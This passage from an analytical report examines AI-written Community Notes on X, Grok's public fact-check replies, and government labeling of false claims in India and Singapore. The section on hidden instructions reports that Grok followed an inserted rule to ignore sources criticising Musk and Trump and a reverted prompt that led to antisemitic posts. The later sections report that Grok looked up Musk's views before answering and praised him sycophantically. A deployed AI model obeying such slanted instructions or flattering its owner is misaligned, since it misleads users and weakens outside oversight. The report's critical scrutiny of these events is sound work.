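- A model called ClaimOpinion, trained on past ratings, scores each note on whether raters are likely to think it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 15 must score above the lowest 20% of notes that raters have approved, and no more than 15 may score below the lowest 5%.

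None of these checks tests whether a note is true, so a polite note with a working link can pass even if it is false. X leaves that judgment to the raters. Few accounts fail the checks. Of the 65 that started, 32 went on to publish notes, 15 passed but never published, 13 never completed 50 trial notes, and five failed, all on the ClaimOpinion test.

A writer that passes gets a daily quota based on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by its total notes. A writer with 14 Helpful and 4 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10%.

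| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

X calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and over the last two weeks, and uses the higher figure. The two-week figure leaves out notes that have neither a verdict nor ten ratings, so that working on obscure posts does not count against a writer. New writers start at ten notes a day. The limit drops to five a day if raters reject three of a writer's last five notes to receive a verdict, and to two if they reject eight of the last ten.

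Under these rules, the average volunteer would be allowed only the minimum of five notes a day. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4% (the difference between the two).

People can write a note on any post, but AI writers must choose from four feeds. X fills these according to how many users have asked for a note on a post or questioned it in another way, such as asking X's chatbot Grok whether it is true. In June 2026 the smallest feed had 428 posts a day and the largest had 24,389. AI writers need a good record to see more than the smallest feed, and the largest is open only to those whose Helpful notes have outnumbered their Not Helpful ones by at least 100 in the past 90 days. The median post is about ten hours old when it appears in the smallest feed and three hours old in the largest, so new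 AI writers usually see posts later than established ones do.

X marks every AI note in purple text on the rating form, so raters know that software wrote it. The marking does not show whose software it was.

### How X's own writer works

The busiest AI writer is the Community Writer, which X's engineers built and run under several accounts. According to Miller and colleagues, it uses the same public interface as other AI writers and must meet the same quotas. The engineers froze its design from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure it, and its record for that period shows how much it discards.

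The first step is to choose posts. A model predicts whether each post will receive a Helpful note from anybody, based on the post's wording, its engagement and its author's history with Community Notes. Over the four weeks, the model kept 116,649 of the 682,889 posts in the largest feed. This filter saves a lot of work but loses some good candidates. The feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note became Helpful before filtering and 55.8% afterwards.

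Grok 4.20, a general model, and CN Grok, a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data, then research each post on the web and on X. Either can decline to write a note if the post needs no correction or the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise, each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one from each model.

Other software then screens the drafts. One model predicts whether raters will approve the note. Another compares the note with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a specific earlier mistake. For posts with pictures or video, a third looks at screenshots of the post and of the sources. If the note claims that a video is old, the source has to show the same video. That check targets mistakes like the one in a draft note by an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which misdated MSNBC's video of the Boston protest,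 as the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported.

From the largest feed, the Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981, and had 946 become Helpful.

After the software submits a note, it checks the note's ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks unlikely to succeed. It can do this after three ratings if the prediction has very high confidence, and after five otherwise. Deletion saves volunteers from spending time on notes that would probably fail, but it also lets a few quick raters remove a note that others might have approved later. This could help organised groups that already try to vote notes down.

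Nearly every stage of the process is designed to win raters' approval. This makes sense if raters reward accuracy, and their preference for neutral wording and good sources suggests that they often do. But software trained to win approval also learns to avoid posts where raters tend not to approve accurate notes.

### Notes drafted by Grok and revised by people

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, and Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) identified Grok as their writer. When a contributor with a strong record asks for a note, Grok drafts one. Other contributors rate it and suggest changes, and X's software determines whether to issue a new version.

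De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes produced up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and it rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Revision helped, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. But collaborative notes became Helpful less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people took part. Most collaborative notes were on posts with no other kind of note.

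### Whether AI notes do better than human ones

Several studies have compared AI notes with human ones, and their headline figures seem to contradict each other.

| Source and period | What it compared | AI notes that became Helpful | Other notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street, September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI notes and all human notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | One AI writer and people, on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
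| Miller and colleagues, June 2026 | The Community Writer, including notes it deleted, and everyone else | 9% | about 6% |

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the Washington free-market think tank R Street, covered 423,915 notes, 31,464 of them written by 24 AI accounts. Raters approved AI notes twice as often as human notes overall and nearly three times as often on politics (15.8% against 5.7%). Among notes that received a verdict, they approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. This last comparison leaves out the great majority of notes, including those on which the two political sides disagreed.

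AI writers and volunteers work on different posts, which weakens R Street's comparison. X gives AI writers only posts that users have already questioned, and many people are likely to read and rate notes on those. Volunteers also write about obscure posts where a note may never get ten ratings.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer at MIT and ran it on X for three months, where it wrote 1,614 notes on posts that also received 1,332 notes from people. The human notes became Helpful 18.0% of the time, twice R Street's rate for human notes across the platform and the same as its rate for AI notes. Much of the AI advantage in R Street's figures therefore probably comes from the choice of posts.

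Human notes did better than AI notes on the raw figures in Li and Bakker's study, but the gap reflects timing as well as quality. X released posts to the AI writer only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first in 66% of cases, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. X's scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings. A note whose ratings average 0.5 after the usual adjustments scores about 0.43 with 51 ratings and is displayed, but with 22 ratings it scores only about 0.36 and stays hidden.

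Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 individual ratings, scored from 0 for Not Helpful to 1 for Helpful. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This matters when a note needs approval from both sides, because better writing helps least with the side that is harder to persuade. When Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had higher helpfulness scores, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. But the difference in how many AI and human notes would have been displayed was too small to rule out chance.

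The 9% for June comes from X's own figures, which add up to about 40,000 notes submitted and 3,600 rated Helpful. Counting deleted notes, DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator also arrived at about 9% in *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (2026). That rate is similar to those of other successful bots and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers. R Street's 18% is higher partly because AI accounts wrote far fewer notes during its study. In February, their busiest month in the study, they submitted 8,109 notes, about a fifth of what X's writer alone submitted in four weeks of June. R Street may also have missed deleted notes, which can drop out of the public files.

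X's AI writer still did better than average. In June it wrote 41% of the proposed notes and 52% of the Helpful ones, which implies that about 6% of everyone else's notes succeeded. Its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes weak notes early. R Street had also found that AI writers needed fewer ratings per Helpful note, 304 compared with 908 for people.

A success rate of 9% would normally allow only 43 notes a day, yet X's accounts together averaged about 1,430. The two-week hit rate probably explains the difference, because it excludes notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. X's writer abandons many of its unsuccessful notes before they reach ten ratings.

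Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. They report that 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had no human proposal, and that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But according to DiResta, X's accounts wrote 55% of the Helpful notes in September 2026. That leaves everyone else with about 84% of the number volunteers alone had produced a year earlier (45% of 1.86), so volunteers were getting at least 16% fewer notes published.

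AI writers may not have caused that fall. R Street saw no drop in the number of notes people wrote up to March 2026. But when X's AI writer and someone else both propose notes on a post, X's is first 60% of the time, and volunteers have little reason to write a note when one has already been proposed. Indicator warned in January that AI writers might weaken people's incentives to write notes.

All these figures measure approval, not accuracy. The 2024 study found nearly all of a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, but it predates AI writers. The Columbia Journalism Review's analysis in November 2025 found elementary errors in AI drafts. One said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was in his second term when it was written. Raters did not approve that draft. R Street found that the most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, and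 in its press summary it blamed targeting that selects posts with no factual claim. AI notes also rely heavily on Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and other professional outlets, so they depend on human reporters just as volunteers' notes do.

### A bot for the midterms

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms. It looks for requests for notes about American elections, finds evidence, and uses several models to sort the requests, draft corrections and check one another's output. DiResta approves each note before it goes to the raters.

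The bot's first difficulty is reaching reliable sources. DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, as do social networks. An election official may have explained a suspicious-looking video on Facebook, where people can read it, but the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation on a site it can open. The bot could read posts on X if DiResta paid for access to X's data or to Grok, which she describes as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

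Some election rumours have no published answer yet. Someone who knows the polling place has to find out what happened, and on election day the officials who could do that are busy running the election. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA could answer such rumours on its "Rumor Control" page because it was in touch with local officials and had staff to write up what they said. A bot that can only search the web can't get information this way.

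The other difficulty is getting raters to agree, since they may not approve a note even if it is accurate and neutrally worded. DiResta gives the example of a note against a viral false claim that James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, had been hospitalised in a mental institution. Both AI writers and volunteers wrote the failed notes on the Spencer Pratt rumour. Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes Will Oremus, who judged in *The Atlantic* just before the midterms that X still could not address most election falsehoods, even with AI writers.

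Adding more notes helps only where there are too few notes. In June, 54% of the notes marked Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten ratings, so a shortage of raters held them back. The other 46% had enough ratings to qualify but not enough agreement among raters.

### Who runs the bots

Anyone can register an AI writer, and at first outsiders seemed to run the program. They included university researchers such as Li and Bakker, and Nathan Young, an independent developer whose bot wrote the first AI note that raters approved. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes the bot's weaknesses. For instance, searching for a post's wording could confuse the model because the wording was often biased.

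The leading bots soon operated on a larger scale than such projects. In November 2025, eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes that the public saw each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, which described the people behind the bots as "hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes showed how much people valued them.

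In early October, X's engineers released their paper and the code behind the Community Writer. The release and a thread by Jay Baxter, the program's engineering lead, showed that X itself operated the bots that wrote most of the published notes. DiResta found that X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September.

X argues that it only supplies notes. Raters decide which notes appear, and the scoring rule treats X's notes like any others. The engineers designed their AI writer to run separately from the company's internal systems, without private access to posts or ratings. They also published its code, its prompts and a list of the accounts it uses, which is more than most bot operators have disclosed.

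DiResta and Mantzarlis reply that the purpose of Community Notes was to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and that X has now regained much of that power. They attribute X's lead to access and scale, and do not think its notes are better than those of its best competitors. X can use its own models and data for free, and has the resources to produce 240,000 drafts in a month to get 3,600 Helpful notes. Its terms also forbid other developers to use X's content to train or fine-tune a foundation model, which largely prevents them from building a rival to CN Grok.

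Raters can reject bad notes, but they can't notice when nobody has proposed a correction, so whoever runs the dominant AI note writer has a large say in which posts get one. X is right that it cannot push a note past the raters, and volunteers can still write about any post they like.

This could bias the system without any bad intent. The model that chooses posts learns from which posts received Helpful notes, so it may give low scores to posts by divisive figures such as Elon Musk, whose posts rarely carry notes. The effect would be hard to distinguish from deliberate favouritism. The published code would help outsiders look for such bias, but much of CN Grok's behaviour comes from training, so they can learn little from the prompts alone about how it chooses what to correct.

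### What would have disclosed it sooner

In X's public data, each contributor's record includes a code that marks AI writers, so researchers could count AI notes almost to the day. Mantzarlis's online tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, put the AI share at 53.6% in mid-May, including collaborative notes. But contributors appear under bird-themed pseudonyms, and no field names the operator. R Street noted that X had not publicly documented who ran the AI accounts.

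The same gap had already hidden a company's involvement. Indicator, not X, revealed that the most active contributor was tied to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity startup that used an automated process to write notes about cryptocurrency scams.

A better audit log is therefore the safeguard that would have revealed the operator. X could add a field to the log that names the operator whenever a company, including X, runs an account. Volunteers need pseudonyms because a government or an angry crowd might punish them for a correction, but that reason doesn't apply to the platform's own software. Publishing the scoring rule could not have revealed the operator, since the rule does not depend on who wrote a note. An author's request for additional review of a single note could not have done so either. Auditors with access to a platform's internal data under EU law could have found out, but only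 if they had thought to ask.

Earlier disclosure would also have changed the advice that X received. R Street's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* recommended that X direct scarce raters to the writers with the best records. By September, following that advice would often have meant directing volunteers to rate X's own notes.

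## Grok's verdicts on request: a label without a procedure

Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and the chatbot posts its verdict underneath. Volunteers can't vote down these verdicts before the public sees them, as they can when Grok drafts a Community Note. Grok's developer, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also owns X.

Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?* that Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer a sample of requests from January and February 2026. Its verdict is a reply, so it is less prominent than a note attached to the post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that the median Grok reply in spring 2025 had 44 views and no likes. But everyone reading the thread can still see a named person's post labeled false.

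### What the author can do about it

X does not appear to offer a post's author any formal appeal against a Grok reply. The author can argue with Grok in the thread, but the same software answers again, perhaps differently. DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group, studied about 130,000 posts for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) and found that Grok gave conflicting verdicts during the fighting that June.

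People whose claims Grok labels false also often have little evidence to respond to. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence at all.

European law probably doesn't supply the missing procedure, because the Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons applies to restrictions, and Grok's reply under a post doesn't restrict the post.

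xAI does not appear to keep a public record of the verdicts it has corrected. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most?* reports that X's head of product has corrected Grok in public, but that depends on an executive noticing the error. Outsiders have built a partial record of Grok's answers. Indicator tracks the posts that attract the most requests and gives Grok's typical answer to each. Wack and Warren recovered Grok's replies to only 75% of the requests they collected, and 11.5% of the questioned posts were no longer available by August 2026.

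### Who asks, and about what

Users made 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a similar bot from the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren take that count from the latest version of a paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*. The earlier version found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Since a competitor's bot leaned the same way, this is some evidence that Musk's politics had not skewed Grok's ordinary verdicts in 2025.

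Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as a professional fact-check does in similar studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity, so some people evidently judge a verdict by who owns the bot.

A language model that Wack and Warren used to sort requests to Grok classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted.

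Few of the posts people ask Grok about get a Community Note. Bobek and colleagues studied 69,157 posts on which someone had called in Grok for any purpose, including jokes. Volunteers had written a note on 4.9% of them. Wack and Warren counted only posts on which someone had asked Grok to verify something. Of those 29,294 posts, 15.6% had a note and 3.3% had one that X displayed. When a note appeared, it came a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

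Unlike Community Notes, Grok can also confirm that a post is right. Of the questioned posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. Under its rules, X never displays a note saying that a post is accurate, however well raters like it. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and readers saw none of them. An author whom people wrongly doubt may therefore be better off with Grok.

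Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes, which does have a procedure. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes at X could explain part of the shortfall.

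### How often the verdicts are right

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In their first sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the later version, with 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, the two rates were nearly equal, at 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% for the fact-checkers.

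Grok-3 dates from February 2025 and is now several models out of date. Tests of newer chatbots give a mixed picture:

- In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put ten false claims in the news to 11 chatbots, including Grok, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.
- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives, and the chatbots did surprisingly well.
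- Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models gave out misinformation about fake content and false claims, even after Full Fact had published articles on them.
- DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. They concluded that the models need evidence that somebody has selected for them, even when they can reason at length and search the web.

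ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok missed some manipulated material during this year's war in Iran but got other items right, sometimes by citing fact-checkers.

The NewsGuard, NPR and Full Fact tests measure how often a chatbot accepts claims already known to be false. They provide almost no information about how often it calls a true post false, which is the mistake a post's author would want to appeal. That error rate matters a great deal because about half of the posts people ask about may be true, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of it for the current Grok.

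### When the experts disagree

An appeal assumes that a better-informed person can find the right answer. The 59.3% agreement among fact-checkers puts that in doubt. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judging whether claims in AI-written news were true also had an agreement score of only 0.39 out of 1. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence covered most states.

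Medical evidence does not ensure agreement on a verdict either. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each judged the same five claims against the same research abstracts. Their agreement stayed low after several rounds of changes to the task.

The best evidence on the other side is older. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) cites research showing very high agreement among fact-checking organisations. It also found that contributors to Community Notes agreed with users who linked to fact-checks on 80.2% of the 581 tweets both had covered. Much of the difference is probably due to selection, because fact-checkers choose claims they expect to be able to settle, whereas people can ask Grok about any claim.

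Some arithmetic shows what this does to an appeal. Suppose that every post is either true or false, and that each fact-checker is right with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For agreement to be 59.3%, q, the chance that a fact-checker's verdict is right, has to be about 72%. If one fact-checker judges 1,000 posts and a second, equally accurate, hears an appeal on every one, the second will reverse about 407 verdicts. Half of those reversals correct a mistake and half introduce one, so the appeals leave as many wrong verdicts as before. A majority vote of three reviewers would be right about 80% of the time, and a majority of five about 86%. Real fact-checkers use more than two ratings and share blind spots, so these numbers are only illustrative.

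To be more accurate than the first decision, an appeal needs more than an independent reviewer. It has to add something the first decision lacked, such as more reviewers or the author's own evidence. It can also be limited to a narrower question that is usually easy to settle, such as whether the verdict addresses what the post says or whether the cited source exists. John Stossel's complaint against Meta's fact-checkers was of this kind. If several reviewers look at the same evidence and still disagree, I would remove the label or replace it with a notice that experts disagree.

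A human reviewer's verdict shouldn't automatically override the software's, either. In *NewsBench*, senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 cases where experts had called a claim true and an AI judge had called it false. They found that in 60% of these cases the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

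### The hidden instructions

The closest thing Grok has to published criteria is its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user's question. In February 2025, users found a new line in it that told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

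Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read its prompts. The change protected the company's owner from criticism, but he had a point, since outsiders caught it by reading the rule and could hardly have established it from a single verdict.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball salaries or cartoons. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and admitted, in a statement carried by VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that somebody had bypassed its code review. CNBC reports that xAI's remedies were a stricter review rule, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the prompts on GitHub, a website that records every change to the files stored there.

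The published history proved useful within weeks. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July users noticed an instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. That is a significant rule change for a bot that checks facts largely by reading the news.

The *New York Times* then used the old prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok and asked them 41 political questions from a survey organisation, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The same method would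 work for verdicts on facts, although these questions asked for opinions.

### What the published prompts missed

On 7 July xAI updated code that fed into the @grok bot, and the update brought back obsolete instructions. The bot ran on them for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and posted antisemitic comments and praise of Hitler. xAI later quoted one of the instructions, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that this text appeared nowhere in the prompt history on GitHub, which xAI had been updating by hand. Even a tamper-evident log would not have helped, because it protects only recorded entries and xAI had not recorded this instruction.

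Published prompts also do not record changes that xAI makes in training. That July, Musk said he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model did this because it reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. xAI added an instruction to stop this.

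In November 2025 the Grok bot on X began to praise Musk extravagantly. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* checked the published prompts and found nothing that clearly explained it. xAI had updated them three days earlier to tell Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. Somebody deleted at least some of the posts. xAI had also released a new model, Grok 4.1, that week after what The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* calls a two-week silent rollout. During the rollout, users could not be sure which model was answering them. Nobody outside xAI can say whether the new model caused the praise.

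A useful log would need test results as well as the model version, because a version number does not show how the model behaves. After every change to the prompt or the model, xAI, or preferably somebody independent, could put the same few hundred claims to Grok, including claims about Musk and his companies, and publish the answers. The *New York Times* could test old prompts only because xAI had published them, and outsiders cannot test a model that the company has withdrawn.

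### Going to court

A person harmed by a false verdict can still sue. The best case may belong to someone who took no part in the exchange, such as a person falsely accused in a post to which Grok replies "true". An author whose post Grok calls false has a weaker case, because the verdict is more about a claim than a person, and the American court in Stossel's case treated similar labels as opinion.

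In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It reasoned that the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI warned users about mistakes, and Walters could not show any loss. That reasoning would apply less well to Grok, because its replies are public and strangers read them.

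In September 2025, the Hamburg regional court in Germany issued a provisional order forbidding xAI to repeat Grok's false claim on X that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group that relies on donations. Such an order covers only one claim about one organisation, and it does not correct the claim for people who have already read it.

Governments have remedies that ordinary people with complaints do not. Turkey restricted access to Grok in July 2025 after the bot posted insults about the country's president.

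## Governments that label claims: India, Singapore and Brazil

A government that objects to a label can block the service that produced it, as Turkey did with Grok. It can also decide for itself which claims are false. India tried this, and Singapore and Brazil do it now, each with different officials in charge.

| | India (rule struck down in 2024) | Singapore | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A fact-checking unit inside the central government | Any minister | Electoral judges |
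| What happens to the post | The platform removes it or risks liability for it | It stays up with a correction notice | It comes down, and so do identical copies |
| Who hears a challenge | A committee that the government appoints, or the courts | The minister who ordered the correction, then the High Court | The electoral courts |

### India: a unit that checked claims about its employer

In April 2023 the Indian government amended the IT Rules, which set the conditions for safe harbour, platforms' legal protection from liability for what their users post. The amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to carry information about the central government's business that a government fact-checking unit had identified as fake, false or misleading (Rishikaa and Bhandari, 2024, *Bombay High Court Strikes Down the Amendment to the IT Rules*).

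The government argued that a platform could satisfy the rule by leaving the post up with a disclaimer. But platforms earn almost nothing from any single post and could end up in court over somebody else's post if they judged this wrongly, so most would probably have deleted whatever the unit flagged.

The political comedian Kunal Kamra and the Editors Guild of India challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where two judges gave a split verdict on 31 January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck the rule down. He thought the government should not judge claims about itself, that "fake, false or misleading" was too vague, and that the rule gave the central government a protection nobody else had. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it because she read it as targeting deliberate falsehoods, not satire or criticism. She also thought it wrong to presume that officials were biased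 merely because the government had appointed them, and noted that users could still go to court.

Gokhale's point about bias is fair, since the state pays judges too. But judges hear both sides, give reasons and are hard to dismiss. The rule did not require the unit to hear from the author before reaching its verdict or to give reasons, nor did it protect the unit's members from dismissal. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) expected the unit to consist entirely of the government's own appointees.

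The split sent the case to a third judge. According to the Supreme Court of India (2024), the government's lawyers had earlier promised to hold off on setting up the unit, and had extended that promise 11 times. On 20 March 2024, while the case was pending, the government set up the unit within its Press Information Bureau, which handles official publicity. The Supreme Court suspended the unit the next day, JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024) reports.

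The third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel on 20 September 2024. He found that the rule violated the constitutional rights to equality, free speech and the practice of a profession, and went beyond the Act under which the government had made it. SabrangIndia also lists a breach of natural justice, the Indian counterpart of due process, which includes the principle that nobody should judge their own case. On 26 September, the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024) made the result final. Gokhale, whose view had lost, was one of the two judges who delivered the judgment.

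The ruling ended the labeling scheme, but Indian officials could still press platforms to remove posts. Under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, a platform loses its safe harbour if it ignores an official notice to remove unlawful content. Officials send many of these notices through a government website called Sahyog. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, found that officials were using the section to make Meta and X take down posts, with little transparency or legal recourse for the people who wrote them.

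Kamra has challenged Sahyog too, but the Bombay High Court adjourned the case on 11 September 2026 without setting a new date (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). The rules do not require anyone to tell a user about a takedown order, but Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reported in October that a High Court had held such notice essential to natural justice. Users cannot appeal against an order they do not know about, whereas a "false" label at least tells them that somebody has judged their claim.

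### Singapore: the minister decides, then reconsiders

Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, passed in 2019, posts that the government labels false usually stay online. The Act's main tool is the correction direction, which the Singapore Courts say requires whoever made a statement to publish a notice that it is false. Any minister can have one issued if a statement of fact is false and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. Ignoring a direction is a crime, and the notice generally has to stay up during an appeal.

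The first appeal goes to the minister who ordered the correction. The Act's regulations give the minister two working days to answer, and the government has said that a court hearing could follow within about nine days of the first request. The process is quick, but the first stage has the same weakness as an appeal to Meta's fact-checkers, because whoever made the decision also reviews it. This stage is mainly useful when the minister has made an obvious mistake.

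The High Court then considers the matter afresh. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, the judges must decide for themselves whether the statement is false, and a further appeal needs permission. The appeal to the High Court does not cover the minister's view of the public interest. It can succeed only if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, if the person did not communicate it in Singapore, or if compliance is technically impossible.

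In October 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled on two appeals together. One came from the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, and the other from The Online Citizen, a news site often critical of the government. The court set out five steps for judges to follow:

1. Establish which material the minister has singled out, and what the minister takes it to mean.
2. Decide whether the material really makes that statement.
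3. Decide whether a reasonable person would take it as a statement of fact.
4. Decide whether it is false, which under the Act includes misleading.
5. Decide whether anyone communicated it in Singapore.

The second step covers complaints like John Stossel's, that Meta's fact-checkers had rebutted a claim he never made.

The two lower-court judges had disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. According to The Global Legal Post's *Singapore judge rules burden of proof lies with government*, the judge in the first case put it on the government, citing the constitutional right to free speech, although the party still lost. In *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v AG* (2021), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the Act and put the burden on the person who made the statement. But it rejected the Attorney-General's argument that a statement can count as a falsehood before a court has found it false.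 Malay Mail (2021) reports that the judges thought it "untenable" to call a statement false merely because a minister had said it was.

The burden of proof matters most when the government holds the evidence. The Online Citizen published a statement by a Malaysian group, Lawyers for Liberty, alleging that Singapore's prison service used "brutal and unlawful" methods of execution. The Ministry of Home Affairs later stressed that the site had not tried to prove any of the allegations (MHA 2021). That criticism is reasonable given how serious the allegations were, but it is hard to see how a small news site could prove what happens in an execution chamber, even if the allegations were true.

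Judges can reduce this problem by drawing conclusions from officials' failure to produce evidence. In a later case about a conversation between police officers and an elderly woman, the person who had received the direction argued that missing body-camera footage should count against the government. Legal Wires reports that the High Court refused, because the police had produced all the relevant recordings. The court could therefore check the minister's account against the recordings, but similar evidence may not exist in disputes over prisons or internal policy.

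In an appeal by the Singapore Democratic Party, the Court of Appeal set aside half of a direction that the Ministry of Manpower had issued on 14 December 2019. The direction attributed to the party the claim that "Local PMET employment has gone down" (PMET stands for professionals, managers, executives and technicians). The ruling came almost 22 months after the direction, according to *Court of Appeal’s Judgment on POFMA*, a statement by the party's lawyers, Eugene Thuraisingam LLP. Singapore had held a general election in between.

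The government argues that a correction under the Act adds information without removing any, since readers can see the original claim beside the official reply, and that a court has the last word. This is an advantage over the Indian scheme and over fact-checks that cut a post's reach. Critics object that only ministers can use the power. A minister who misstates an employment figure does not have to put a notice on the speech, and an opposition party cannot demand one. On appeal, judges can test each direction on its facts, but they cannot ask why the minister picked that statement and ignored a worse one by an ally.

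### Brazil: one ruling for every copy

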